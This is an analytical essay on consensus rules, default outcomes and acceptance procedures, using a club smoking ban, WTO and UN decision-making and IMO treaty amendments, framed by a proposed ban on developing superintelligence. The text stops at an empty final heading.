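# Consensus by silence or by stated agreement: who can block a ban, and who can block its end

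## What happens when a group fails to decide?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of advanced AI, published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, together with "strong public buy-in". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; the web copy is dated later than the launch), contains the full text, and *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) is a copy posted to a forum on 22 October 2025. A context paragraph, reprinted with the sentence in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (thezvi), defines superintelligence as AI that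 can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release sets the bar a little lower, at "most" cognitive tasks.

The sentence sets two conditions for ending a ban. It does not specify who would judge whether they are met, by what rule, or how a ban would start. The phrase "not lifted before" makes the conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a ban could continue after both were met. Signatories did not intend a finished policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, wrote that much work remained. Dean Ball, a policy writer who criticised the Statement, objected in particular to the clause on ending the ban. He wrote that he would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence, but that he could not see how research would proceed under a ban that lasts until someone shows the technology to be safe.

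People often argue about how much agreement a group that makes its own rules should need before it can act. They argue less about what happens when the group fails to agree, although this often determines who gets their way. The example of a small club with one shared room shows why.

### The default

The default is what happens if the group makes no decision. Suppose a club of ten people shares a common room, and all ten must agree to any change in how they use it. If smoking has always been allowed there, and nine members want a ban but one does not, smoking continues. If the club has banned smoking since its founding, and nine members want to end the ban but one wants to keep it, the ban stays. In both cases, the lone member wins without persuading anybody, because the default is what that member wants.

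Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, use the term "reversion rule" for the same idea. They challenge the common claim that international cooperation goes only as far as its least enthusiastic participant will accept. They agree that this is true when all must consent and no measure yet exists. Once the group has adopted a measure, though, the member who wanted it most has the final say, because that member can refuse to end it.

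The reversal depends on the existing arrangement continuing when the group fails to agree. Hovi and Sprinz point out that members might instead go back to deciding individually. In the club, anyone who wanted to smoke would then do so, and one smoker is enough to stop the other nine from having clear air. A smoker therefore gains from deadlock whenever the club has to reach a new agreement, however long it has had a ban.

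The default does not have to be the way things are now. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, note that a group could logically make any option the default, and that option would then win "even if no one votes for it", so long as no rival gathered enough support. The club's founders could have written that smoking stops next January unless the members agree otherwise, in which case members who dislike smoke would not need to win agreement for a ban.

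Requiring all ten to agree is the extreme case. Many groups instead require a supermajority, a share of votes above one half, such as two thirds. In a club of ten, two thirds means seven votes, since six fall short. If six members favour a ban and four oppose it, smoking continues where it is the default, because the four can block the ban. Where the ban is the default, it stays in place, although its six supporters would be too few to introduce it.

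The more agreement a rule requires, the more the choice of default matters. In a group of ten, if all members must agree, the default determines the outcome whenever one to nine members favour a ban. Under a two-thirds rule, it does so when four, five or six favour it, and under simple majority, only when the group is split five to five.

A group could try to do without a default by requiring the same share of votes for every option, including the existing one. Goodin and List examine this version of the supermajority rule. If ten members vote and seven votes are needed, a split of six for a ban and four against gives no result. Goodin and List prove that no rule can give minorities a veto, treat the options alike, and avoid ties except when the votes split evenly. Simple majority gives minorities no veto, the ordinary supermajority rule does not treat the options alike, and the version without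 a default can end in a tie even when the votes are uneven.

Failing to decide may do no harm if the group can leave the question open, but it can't leave this one open, because tomorrow somebody will smoke in the common room or nobody will. Rae (1975), whom Goodin and List quote, saw the same problem with requiring unanimity on everything: a group might find that it had "both refused to change policy and refused to keep it the same". Goodin and List suggest ways out, such as handing the question to a court or to smaller units within the group. In the club, that might mean letting each table decide. This is workable, but it is also a default, and smoke from one table would reach the others.

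So the default needs its own defence. Goodin and List's example of a well-defended default is the criminal trial, where most people accept that the accused should go free unless the case against them is very strong. They also cite the political theorist Brian Barry, who held that a group with no reason to favour either outcome should decide by simple majority. A member who wants either smoking or the ban to be the default under a demanding rule should therefore give the others a reason why it deserves the benefit of the doubt.

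Real groups can get stuck on how to decide before they reach the question itself. Times Higher Education reported that after someone demanded a no-smoking common room, the philosophers of Birkbeck College spent two years unable to agree on a decision procedure. They settled on a vote, and the proposal lost by 25 to 23. Presumably people could smoke in the room during those two years, so the delay favored those who wanted smoking allowed.

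### Silence and agreement

Groups use the word "agree" for two different procedures. Under objection-based consensus, a decision counts as agreed if no member formally objects, so silence counts as consent. Affirmation-based consensus instead requires stated agreement from every required member.

Silence helps a proposal pass under objection-based consensus but keeps the default in place under affirmation-based consensus. Suppose the chair of the club proposes a smoking ban, three members speak in favour and the other seven say nothing. Under objection-based consensus, the chair can adopt the ban with a formula such as the one Krick (2017), in *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus*, gives as typical: "if there is no further objection, I consider the decision to be taken". If the rule requires all ten to say yes, the ban is not adopted. A member on holiday cannot object,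 so an objection-based club can adopt the ban without her, while a club that needs all ten to agree has to wait until she is back.

The views of the seven quiet members are hard to know. In *Comment s'arrêtent les décisions collectives ?*, Novak interviewed the sociologist Philippe Urfalino, who calls the objection-based procedure "apparent consensus". He explains that silent members may approve and not care to say so, approve with reservations, have no view, or defer to people who know more. Others oppose the proposal but have no argument that the group would accept as valid. He therefore distinguishes consent, which can cover all of these, from approval, which a vote records.

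Urfalino found an early description of the procedure by two political scientists, Jürg Steiner and Robert Dorff, who followed a political party in a Swiss canton for a year and attended almost all its meetings. They had listed in advance the ways the party might decide, but about a third of some two hundred decisions fitted none of them. In these cases, someone typically summed up the discussion, nobody contested the summary, and the party treated the matter as decided. Urfalino takes this as evidence of a separate decision rule, where earlier observers had seen an informal kind of unanimity. The distinction matters in practice because an objection-based decision, unlike a unanimous vote, does not show how many people said yes, only that nobody objected strongly enough to stop it. Krick notes that the support behind such a decision can range from full agreement to domination by a single member.

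A veto, as Krick defines it, is one member's refusal of assent that stops a group decision. If the club decides by either kind of consensus among all ten, every member formally has a veto. Krick doubts that it amounts to much where silence counts as consent. Objecting at the end of a long discussion, when everyone else has settled, is awkward, and more awkward for last month's recruit than for the founder who pays half the rent. She accepts that the awkwardness varies from group to group. Her other argument depends only on the rules. Many groups that work by consensus can take a majority vote when consensus fails. If the club is one of them and a lone smoker objects, the chair calls a vote and the ban passes by nine to one. Because the default for a failed consensus is a vote, whether the room currently allows smoking matters only if the vote fails as well. But if the members have the power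 to vote and never use it, each of them has a veto again.

### Imposing, keeping and lifting

A club may have to make up to three decisions about a ban: whether to impose it, whether to keep it past its end date if it has one, and whether to lift it if it has none. Each has its own default outcome. The table assumes that the club allows smoking at the start and that smoking is allowed again when a ban lapses.

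| Decision | Question before the club | If no decision is taken | Who gains from deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposing | Shall we ban smoking? | Smoking goes on | Smokers |
| Keeping | Shall we renew the ban that runs out on 31 December? | The ban lapses | Smokers |
| Lifting | Shall we end a ban that has no end date? | The ban stays | Members who dislike smoke |

Keeping a ban and lifting one are easy to confuse, because in both cases the club already has a ban and its members disagree about whether to continue it. Suppose a club that uses objection-based consensus has one keen smoker, one member with asthma, and eight people who don't much mind and will say nothing. If the ban has an end date, the chair asks whether anyone objects to renewing it, the smoker objects, and the ban runs out. If the ban has no end date, the chair asks whether anyone objects to lifting it, the member with asthma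 objects, and the ban stays. The same ten people with the same opinions get opposite results depending only on whether the ban was written with an end date.

Now suppose the club uses affirmation-based consensus and requires all ten members to say yes. The results are the same, but neither the smoker nor the member with asthma has to do anything, because the silence of the other eight is enough to defeat a proposal to renew the ban or to lift it. The default can therefore survive even if nobody objects to the proposal, whereas it needs at least one objection when silence counts as consent.

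There is a reasonable case for end dates. Hovi and Sprinz report the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's argument that policies become outdated as circumstances change, but a group cannot abolish a policy that even one member still prefers if all must agree and the existing policy is the default. An end date forces the club to reconsider its ban, but it also lets any member who dislikes the ban end it by refusing to renew it. A club may accept that risk if it thinks smoke is only a nuisance, but probably should not if it thinks smoke could kill the member with asthma.

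A deadlock can be broken in any of the three cases. The political scientist Arild Underdal, whose work Hovi and Sprinz examine, accepted that argument, pressure or payment can move a reluctant party. The other nine might offer the smoker a covered balcony. But the default affects how much they have to offer. A smoker who will be able to smoke if the talks fail can hold out for a heated balcony, while one who faces a permanent ban may accept being allowed to smoke on the doorstep.

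Instead of setting an end date, the club could ban smoking until the ventilation is good enough. Someone would still have to decide when it is, and that decision needs a rule and a default like any other. If all ten members must agree, the member with asthma can keep the ban going by disputing the air readings. If the club leaves the judgment to an engineer, the engineer in effect decides when the ban ends. The club could also have the ban end without a meeting when a meter reaches a set number, but the members would then argue earlier about which meter to buy and which number to choose.

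## How does a decision pass by consensus at the WTO and the UN?

The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members negotiate trade rules among themselves, uses a form of objection-based consensus. Article IX:1 of its founding treaty, the Marrakesh Agreement of 1994, commits members to keep the consensus practice they had followed under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that preceded the WTO. Under footnote 1 to that article, a WTO body has reached consensus on a proposal unless a member present at the meeting "formally objects" to it, so an absent member cannot block a decision.

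### The WTO footnote

*MC14 in Yaoundé* (Naidu, 2026) splits the WTO's definition of consensus into three elements, all of which must hold: a WTO body meets, members are present, and nobody present formally objects. A government that opposes a decision therefore can't block it if it has no delegate in the room or if its delegate says nothing.

An objection also has to come in time and in a form the chair recognises. In December 2025 the chair of the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, asked members to endorse an "overall assessment" of preparations for the next conference, and the Council "so agreed". The United States immediately replied that the item was not up for decision and that "we did not agree to anything". According to Naidu, the chair explained that members had endorsed only the overall focus of the work, did not treat the American statement as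 a formal objection, and went on with the preparations. The United States' silence before the decision therefore counted as consent.

Article IX:1 also provides that where consensus fails, "the matter at issue shall be decided by voting", with one vote for each member. Ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes cast, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Tensions between consensus and voting in WTO decision making*. Some decisions need more, such as the three quarters of members required to adopt a binding interpretation of the treaties, or to grant a waiver (a temporary release from an obligation) after up to 90 days of trying for consensus. If all 166 members voted on an ordinary matter, 83 could block it, since a tie is not a majority. In practice, a single member can block a decision because members hardly ever vote.

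The text of the GATT provided only for voting. *Decision making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) points out that the word "consensus" did not appear in the 1947 treaty and that deciding by consensus was a habit governments developed. The Marrakesh negotiators wrote this habit into the new treaty and kept voting as a fallback.

Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (2025) identifies very few votes in thirty years, including the one that admitted Ecuador in 1995. Van den Bossche, a former chair of the WTO's Appellate Body, argues that members know they can vote but value consensus because it gives small countries an equal voice, at least in theory, and makes negotiation less adversarial. They also expect better compliance, since a government is unlikely to obey a majority that has overridden its vital interests. Members probably also avoid votes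 out of self-interest, because a government that calls one makes it easier for others to outvote it later.

Members disagree about whether this long abstinence from voting has changed the law. In 2026 Australia argued that voting is already available and that the veto rests on practice alone. The African Group and the group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states (ACP) answer that three quarters of a century of constant practice has made consensus the operative rule. *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026) describes both positions and concludes that the dispute is about the status of the practice, not the wording. The wording favours Australia, because "shall" is a strong word, but an outnumbered objector has little to fear from a right to vote that nobody exercises.

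### The agreements that one member could stop

A plurilateral agreement binds only the WTO members that join it. To become part of WTO law, it must be added to Annex 4 of the Marrakesh Agreement. Under Article X:9, ministers may add it "exclusively by consensus", so they cannot resort to a vote if consensus fails.

In February 2024, at a ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi, 126 members, 90 of them developing countries, asked the WTO to add the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, which is meant to make foreign investment easier. India refused, although the agreement would have placed no obligation on it. According to Van den Bossche, India has consistently opposed negotiations that not all members had approved, and it wants the WTO to deal with older promises to developing countries before it takes up new subjects. The request came back to the General Council six times over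 the following year. India blocked it each time, and South Africa and Türkiye joined in.

A second agreement, on electronic commerce, also failed to gain consensus. Its 66 participants asked the General Council to add it in February and again in December 2025. At the first attempt Pakistan, Bangladesh, Brazil and Indonesia also withheld support. The participants then went ahead with interim arrangements that rely on the WTO's staff and facilities, and the dispute shifted to whether they may do so. At the General Council of 5 and 6 October 2026, the United States criticised the WTO's Director-General for accepting the deposit of the agreement, and the European Union defended her right to accept it, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

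In both cases the agreement stays outside WTO law by default, so India needed no allies or counter-proposal to keep it out. The Marrakesh Agreement does not stop 66 governments from making a treaty among themselves, but they cannot use WTO institutions for it, including the procedure for settling disputes.

### Reservations, objections and votes at the UN

An objection has a different effect in the United Nations (UN) General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. The main part of the Assembly's rules of procedure covers voting but does not mention consensus, which developed through practice. The UN Office of Legal Affairs has therefore had to explain the term case by case. UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's commission on international trade law, collected the office's opinions in a note on its own working methods.

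The lawyers repeatedly wrote that consensus has no definitive or authoritative interpretation. They explained that in UN practice, people generally take it to mean adopting a decision without a formal objection or a vote. Consensus differs from unanimity because a state can let a decision through while disagreeing with parts of it.

A state that disagrees with a text but does not block it can make a reservation, which puts its disagreement on the record while the text passes. In 1973 African members of UNCITRAL had reservations about a paragraph on commercial arbitration that referred to a European convention. The commission adopted the decision and reported it as unanimous, and the African countries protested in another UN body that there had been no consensus on that paragraph. At a later session, France did not oppose consensus on sending a draft convention to the General Assembly, but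 asked for the report to include its full statement on the draft's shortcomings.

A state can also announce that it is taking no part in the decision. The chair may then declare consensus as if that state were absent. A state that makes no such announcement counts as having taken part, even if it stays silent.

A single state can stop a consensus, but only by objecting formally or asking for a vote, which the lawyers treat as having the same effect. The body must then vote, even if the majority would rather not. It can't require a second state to back the request, because the right to vote comes from the UN Charter. The exceptions are the few bodies whose rules allow decisions only by consensus, as in some arms talks.

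A lone objector can usually block a decision at the WTO, but in the General Assembly the objection usually leads to a vote that the objector loses. If 149 states favour a resolution and one opposes it, the objector can prevent consensus, but the others will adopt the resolution by 149 to 1. The UN Secretariat gave an example of how votes are counted in a paper that the Assembly's president sent to member states (Muhammad-Bande, 2020). If 150 states vote yes or no, ten abstain and 33 do not reply, the resolution needs 76 votes to pass, because only the 150 count. Seventy-five opponents could therefore block it, since the Assembly treats a tie as a rejection.

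The WTO and the UN differ more in their members' habits than in their written rules. Both provide for a vote when consensus fails. UNCITRAL agreed in 1968 to seek consensus and to vote if it could not reach it, yet by 2007 it had held only one formal vote, in 1978, on whether to reopen a decision about moving its secretariat to Vienna. When members could not agree on parts of a draft convention in the early 1970s, they put those parts in square brackets and left them for a diplomatic conference. A UN body can thus get used to avoiding votes, as the WTO has, but any one of its members can end that habit by asking for a vote.

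The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea contains a third arrangement. Article 161 governs the council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor. It defines consensus as "the absence of any formal objection" and, unlike the WTO footnote, does not mention presence at a meeting. The council's president must find out within 14 days whether anyone would object to a proposal. If so, the president must convene a conciliation committee of up to nine members to look for a text that everyone can accept. If the committee fails, it reports the grounds of the opposition, and the objection still blocks the proposal on questions that the article reserves for consensus.

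### How a silence procedure works

A silence procedure applies objection-based consensus without a meeting. The General Assembly adopted one on 27 March 2020, in decision 74/544, when the COVID-19 pandemic had closed its hall. The instructions are in the UN General Assembly's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions*, and they run as follows:

1. The Assembly's president consults its steering committee, then sends the draft to every member state with a deadline at least 72 hours away.
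2. A state that objects writes to the president before the deadline.
3. If nobody writes, the president sends a letter confirming that the Assembly has adopted the draft. States with reservations can then publish their explanations.
4. If anybody objects, the president informs members that someone has broken the silence. The draft does not pass, and the president may send it back to its sponsors or to a facilitator for more talks.
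5. A revised draft can go out under a new deadline, again at least 72 hours away.

Under these instructions the Assembly could not vote, so for a time every UN member had the kind of veto that WTO members have. The Secretariat's paper of April 2020 proposed solving this with an electronic vote, with at least 24 hours' notice and at least an hour to respond. A state that did not reply under the silence procedure helped to adopt the draft, but it would have counted as absent in the proposed vote. The Secretariat also suggested requiring at least 97 replies for a valid vote, whereas a draft under the silence procedure would pass even if none of the 193 states replied.

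The Assembly had avoided voting once before, in 1964, so as not to apply one of its own rules. Under Article 19 of the Charter, states that fall far enough behind on their dues lose their vote, and the Soviet Union and France were among those at risk. Footer (1997), in *The Role of Consensus in GATT/WTO Decision-making*, does not count this as consensus proper. In her account, consensus involves negotiating until the controversial points are gone, whereas mere non-objection is a defensive way to avoid a decision that would split the group. By her test, a silence procedure can be either, depending on whether that negotiation took place before the letter went out.

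On 20 February 2026 the chair of the WTO group negotiating limits on fishing subsidies circulated a draft decision for ministers, who were to meet in Yaoundé, Cameroon, at the end of March. He wrote that "unless Members indicate otherwise" by the close of business on 2 March, he would recommend sending the text to ministers through the General Council. He did not call a formal meeting of his group.

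Naidu objected that this left out most of the footnote's definition. Without a meeting, no members were present to take the floor, raise points of order or formally record their positions. The WTO had used the silence procedure before, but for smaller matters or with permission. In November 2024, for instance, its budget committee agreed at a meeting to use the procedure and endorsed changes to the staff pension plan four days later. The fisheries group had not given its chair such permission. Naidu acknowledges that the chair was short of time. After members reacted, he began to reconsider and to plan a formal meeting.

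He was asking only to forward a text. Ministers would still have had to adopt it, and any of them could have objected in Yaoundé. But a text that seems to have the negotiating group's backing is harder to oppose, and a member that missed the deadline would have had to explain its silence. The fisheries talks were still open in November 2026, when the British ambassador called them the area where the WTO was most likely to make progress (FCDO, *UK Statement for Trade Negotiations Committee*, 2026).

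### Does silence mean consent?

Small delegations give the best reason to doubt that silence means agreement. A poor government may have only a handful of people to cover everything, including meetings held at the same hour, while a large one can assign separate diplomats to fisheries, agriculture and reform. Naidu complains that silence procedures treat such a delegation's failure to follow an issue as agreement. The ordinary WTO rule has a milder version of the same defect, since a member that can't attend can't object. A silence procedure at least lets an absent government object by email, if somebody has read the text.

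Other members stay quiet because they would lose something by objecting. Krick's point that objecting alone is awkward applies to diplomats as well as to clubs, and governments have more to lose, such as aid, market access or a favour they will need next month. Footer quotes two scholars of international institutions, Schermers and Blokker, on the "invisible" minorities that can exist behind apparent unanimity because somebody forced them to agree. They were writing about rules that require everyone's agreement, but such minorities should be even harder to see where nobody has to say yes. Most of the evidence for this argument is missing, because the records of a consensus decision do not show who wanted to object but decided not to.

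How a text reaches the meeting also matters. Before Yaoundé, the facilitator of the WTO's reform talks consulted mainly in small groups and asked members whether they "can live with" his draft. The General Council's chair called three plenary meetings on the subject but opened the floor for discussion at only one. A delegate who first objects at the end of this process is opposing a text that others have worked on for weeks.

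Yet the governments that worry most about silence are the firmest defenders of the consensus rule, which relies on it. In 2024 the ACP and African groups told the General Council that consensus protects "the smallest, poorest and most vulnerable" members from the vagaries of power. They argued that voting strength at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank depends on quotas, while at the WTO any member can secure its interests. Dammu Ravi makes a similar case from India in *India's WTO moment is now* (2026), describing consensus as a founding principle meant to prevent "majoritarian manipulation and coercion through coalitions".

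By his own figures, about 60 of the WTO's 166 members are developed countries or emerging economies, and the other 106 or so are poorer countries that together account for no more than a tenth of world trade. This complicates his argument, because with one vote each the poorer countries would have about 64 per cent of the votes and could win any ordinary vote if they voted together.

The poorer members might not stay united. Two thirds of the ACP's members have joined the investment agreement that India blocked, although the group has nothing positive to say about plurilateral agreements, as Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up as it ought to be* (2026) observes. A rich country that wanted to win a vote could press the poorer members one at a time and stop when it had enough votes, but under consensus it has to win over all of them. This seems the better defence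 of the rule, though all the pressure then falls on whichever member holds out.

The known cases of countries using the veto involve large ones. Van den Bossche names seven governments that blocked or did not support the two plurilateral agreements, and each governs more than fifty million people. By comparison, Samoa, which presented the ACP paper, has about two hundred thousand people. The United States has also used the veto, refusing for years to let the WTO appoint new appeal judges. Small states may still benefit from the veto without using it, if negotiators drop proposals they expect those states to block.

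### The reform talks of 2026

Every submission on the subject that Naidu reviewed in July 2026, including those that would restrict consensus, affirms that it is fundamental to the WTO. The idea that blocking should meet some standard goes back at least to 2024, when Singapore, Switzerland and seven other members proposed "responsible consensus". They asked members to weigh the interests of the whole system against their own, to compromise, and to negotiate using evidence. Türkiye replied that it was unclear how this would work in practice. The ACP and African groups pointed out that Article IX:1 does not contain the word "responsible" and refused to add it.

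The proposals of 2026 are more specific, and Naidu worked out what each would need in law:

| Proposal | Supporters include | What would have to change | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote when consensus fails | Australia | Nothing in the treaty, on Australia's reading | A majority of votes cast, on ordinary matters |
| More use of mediation, abstention and silence procedures | Switzerland, China, the EU | Rules of procedure, or an understanding among members | An ordinary decision, so in practice consensus |
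| Let members attach reservations to decisions | Australia | Article XVI:5, which bars reservations to the treaty | Acceptance by two thirds of members |
| An easier test for procedural decisions | Australia, the EU | Footnote 1 | Acceptance by all members |
| Add plurilateral agreements despite a few objections | Argentina, the United States, the EU, the UK | Article X:9 | Acceptance by all members |

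The changes in the last two rows would take power away from a lone objector, and both need the objector's consent. Two thirds of the members could vote to submit such an amendment for acceptance, but under Article X:2 it would take effect only when every member had accepted it. Reinterpreting the footnote would need only three quarters of the members, but Naidu thinks they cannot do this, because the treaty forbids them to use interpretation to undermine its amendment rules. Defenders of the veto can therefore keep it by doing nothing, just as the member with asthma can keep a smoking ban that has no end date.

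Under Argentina's proposal, a government that wanted to block a plurilateral agreement would have to give written reasons, cite a vital national interest and carry the burden of proof. India might or might not pass this test, but it would have to argue its case before a judge of some kind. Members would have a right to be heard but could no longer simply refuse. Switzerland would have members promise not to block agreements that place no obligation on them and leave their interests unaffected. Van den Bossche would go less far. He would ask blocking members to give reasons and keep negotiating, and would consider votes only where a member abuses the veto on procedural matters, such as the agenda of a meeting.

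On 22 July 2026, WTO members spent a day on twelve proposals about decision-making, under a Japanese facilitator, Katsuro Nagai. Kanth (2026), in *Powerful bloc targets consensus rule sparking push-back from South*, relies on unnamed participants and sympathises with the developing countries, but his account of the two sides matches their written submissions. The African, ACP and least-developed country groups, with India, Brazil, Pakistan and Türkiye, said the problem was the WTO's failure to keep old promises, including those on farm subsidies, rather than the consensus rule. The United States answered that members had fulfilled all the mandates. Australia suggested members could work on the rule without first agreeing on what had gone wrong.

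McLoone's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026) reports that the General Council of 5 and 6 October ended without concrete decisions on reform or on the lapsed moratorium on e-commerce duties. Later that month members discussed proposals on plurilateral agreements and on flexibility for countries with less capacity, and the WTO (2026) reported support for more focused, thematic talks. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) judged that members were keeping the subject alive, "or treading water", until politics allowed real movement.

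Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala warned the Trade Negotiations Committee on 30 November that negotiations were still moving too slowly overall and urged members to use 2027 to recover momentum, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next ministerial conference, where members hope for some outcome on reform, is due in 2028.

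## What changes when silence no longer counts as agreement?

Counting members shows how far objection-based and affirmation-based consensus can differ. Suppose that in a group of n members, y say yes, s stay silent and x object, so n = y + s + x. The silent members are those who abstain, are away or never reply.

- Objection-based consensus passes a proposal if x = 0.
- Affirmation passes it if y reaches a threshold q, which the group chooses in advance.
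- A "present and voting" rule compares y with x and ignores s. If the rule requires two thirds of the votes cast, y must be at least twice x.

### Two proposals before 166 members

Suppose a body the size of the WTO considers two proposals. Two thirds of 166 members is 111.

| | First proposal | Second proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (y) | 120 | 40 |
| Silent (s) | 44 | 126 |
| Object (x) | 2 | 0 |
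| Objection-based consensus | Fails | Passes |
| Two thirds of all members | Passes | Fails |
| Two thirds of those present and voting | Passes | Passes |

The first proposal has three times the support of the second, yet the first fails under consensus and the second passes. Neither rule is always stricter, because consensus depends on opposition and affirmation on support. But if affirmation requires a yes from every member (q = n), it is stricter than consensus, since a proposal that everyone has approved has no objectors.

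The choice of rule also changes whom a proposal's sponsors must persuade. Under consensus, the first proposal's sponsors need only persuade two governments not to object. Under affirmation, the second proposal's sponsors would need 71 more governments to say yes to reach two thirds of all members. Opponents need just one government willing to object publicly under consensus, but under affirmation they need at least 56 members to withhold agreement, which they can do by staying silent.

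A proposal can pass easily under the present-and-voting rule when few members take part. Forty yes votes are enough to pass the second proposal, even if the other three quarters of the members are silent. But with only 40 yes votes, 21 objectors could defeat it, compared with the 56 needed if all 166 members voted.

### Why shipping law gave up counting acceptances

The early treaties of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, used explicit acceptance, under which a change took effect only after enough states, usually two thirds, had declared that they accepted it. According to IMO's *Conventions*, a change normally needed more acceptances than the original treaty had needed to take effect. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted six amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea, known as SOLAS. None received enough acceptances, and in 1974 governments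 wrote them all into a new treaty.

The same governments had adopted those amendments, so opposition is an unlikely explanation. Ministries and parliaments probably had more urgent business than notifying the IMO of their acceptance.

In the 1970s the IMO adopted tacit acceptance, under which a treaty change binds states unless enough of them object by a deadline. Blocking a change to most of the technical parts of the 1974 SOLAS treaty takes objections from more than a third of the governments, or from governments whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. The IMO reports that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. Other things changed between the 1960s and the 1980s, but six failures out of six is unlikely to be chance. A treaty-database entry, *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V*, records a typical case under another shipping treaty, in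 which no government objected by 1 February 2005 and the change took effect six months later.

That other treaty is MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships. Its *Article 16* contains both procedures. Changes to the annexes, which hold the technical rules, go through tacit acceptance unless the body that adopts the change chooses explicit acceptance. Changes to the main articles, and whole new annexes, always need explicit acceptance. The table uses the figure of 108 Parties to Annex VI, on air pollution, from IMO's guide to its climate rules. Global Maritime Forum's *A guide to the IMO's Net-Zero Framework* gives a newer figure of 111, which would raise each threshold slightly.

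| | Tacit acceptance | Explicit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of Parties | 36 objections stop the change | 72 acceptances needed |
| Share of world tonnage | Objectors with half of it stop the change | Accepting Parties must have at least half of it |
| Effect of a silent Party | Helps the change take effect | Helps to stop it |
| Time | At least ten months to object, then six more | Six months after the thresholds are met, with no deadline for meeting them |
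| Whom it binds | All Parties except those that opt out | Only Parties that accept |

Under tacit acceptance, a change fails if 36 Parties object, while under explicit acceptance it fails if 37 Parties do not accept it, whether they object or stay silent. If 50 Parties accept, 40 say nothing and 18 object, and tonnage is no obstacle, the change takes effect under tacit acceptance and fails under explicit acceptance.

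Under tacit acceptance, two thirds of the Parties present and voting must adopt a change before silence can count as agreement to it. A Party can also opt out by declaring, before the change takes effect, that it does not accept the change or that its express approval is necessary.

### The Net-Zero Framework

The Net-Zero Framework is a plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions from large ships. It sets a fuel standard that tightens each year and charges ships that miss it. Governments drafted it as an amendment to MARPOL's Annex VI, and an IMO committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions.

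IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers, warned in *Experts' latest responses as IMO's climate deal sets course* that the vote of 63 to 16 for the draft was not enough, because adoption would need two thirds of all 108 Parties. The IMO's own guide gives a different rule, under which only yes and no votes count. The draft would comfortably pass under that rule, with 80 per cent in favour. Under consensus, the 16 objections would have blocked it. The comparison is rough, because only Parties to Annex VI may vote on adoption.

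The committee met again from 14 to 17 October 2025 to adopt the plan. On 15 October the United States asked it to switch to explicit acceptance. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia argued that a slower procedure suited a plan that deeply divided governments. The American delegation accused supporters of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate". Denmark, Canada, Kenya and others wanted to keep the usual procedure, and Brazil said that "explicit acceptance sometimes simply does not work". The chair, Harry Conway of Liberia, found that most speakers favoured tacit acceptance and sent the matter to a drafting committee.

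The American argument has some merit, because silence is a reasonable sign of consent to a small technical change, and this was a much larger one. The shipping association BIMCO pointed out in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that the plan would require scarce, expensive fuels and collect vast sums for a new fund, which is far from the usual content of MARPOL. But BIMCO also explained that switching to explicit acceptance would have damaged the plan. The text set fixed dates, with the first monitoring year starting on 1 January 2028. Under explicit acceptance nobody could say when the plan would take effect, and some duties might have fallen due before it did.

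Governments could have opted out of the plan, but an opt-out exempts only a country's own ships, and American importers and exporters also rely on ships under other flags. This may explain why the United States fought so hard over procedure. The week before the meeting, three American cabinet secretaries had said they would not tolerate any measure that raised costs for the country's citizens or companies.

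Tonnage made the choice of procedure matter even more. ENGINE's *Ambition won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sapphire Ross of the campaign group Opportunity Green as saying that Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, where many foreign owners register their ships, account for 46.5 per cent of the world's tonnage. Her figure measures what ships can carry, while the treaty uses gross tonnage, a measure of their size, so the sums are approximate. To block the plan under tacit acceptance, the three would have to object formally and find allies with another 3.5 per cent. Under explicit acceptance, they could come close to blocking it by not replying. The Parties together have about 97 per cent of world tonnage, so the others would have 50.5 per cent, and they would fall below half if one more state with a modest fleet failed to reply.

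The committee never voted on the acceptance procedure or the plan. On the Friday morning, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* reports that the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight countries absent. Because abstentions did not count, 54 votes were enough. Fewer than half of the 127 countries that took part supported the motion, and it would have lost by 70 to 57 if all the abstainers had voted no.

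Fifteen countries that had voted for the draft in April, including China, India and Panama, now voted to delay it, according to ENGINE. Ten more moved from yes to abstention, including Greece and Japan. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) describes US threats of port fees and sanctions between the two votes, but nobody outside those governments can tell how many of them changed position out of fear.

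Opponents could have tried to vote the plan down. If all 127 countries had voted, 43 noes would have denied it a two-thirds majority. But few governments want to be on record as having killed it, argue Christiaan De Beukelaer and Beatriz Martinez Romera, two academics who support the plan, in *What are the procedural options for the Net-Zero Framework?* (Lloyd's List). They think explicit acceptance would have suited reluctant governments better, because those governments could have voted yes and then let the plan fail by never sending in their acceptance.

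### What happened in December 2026

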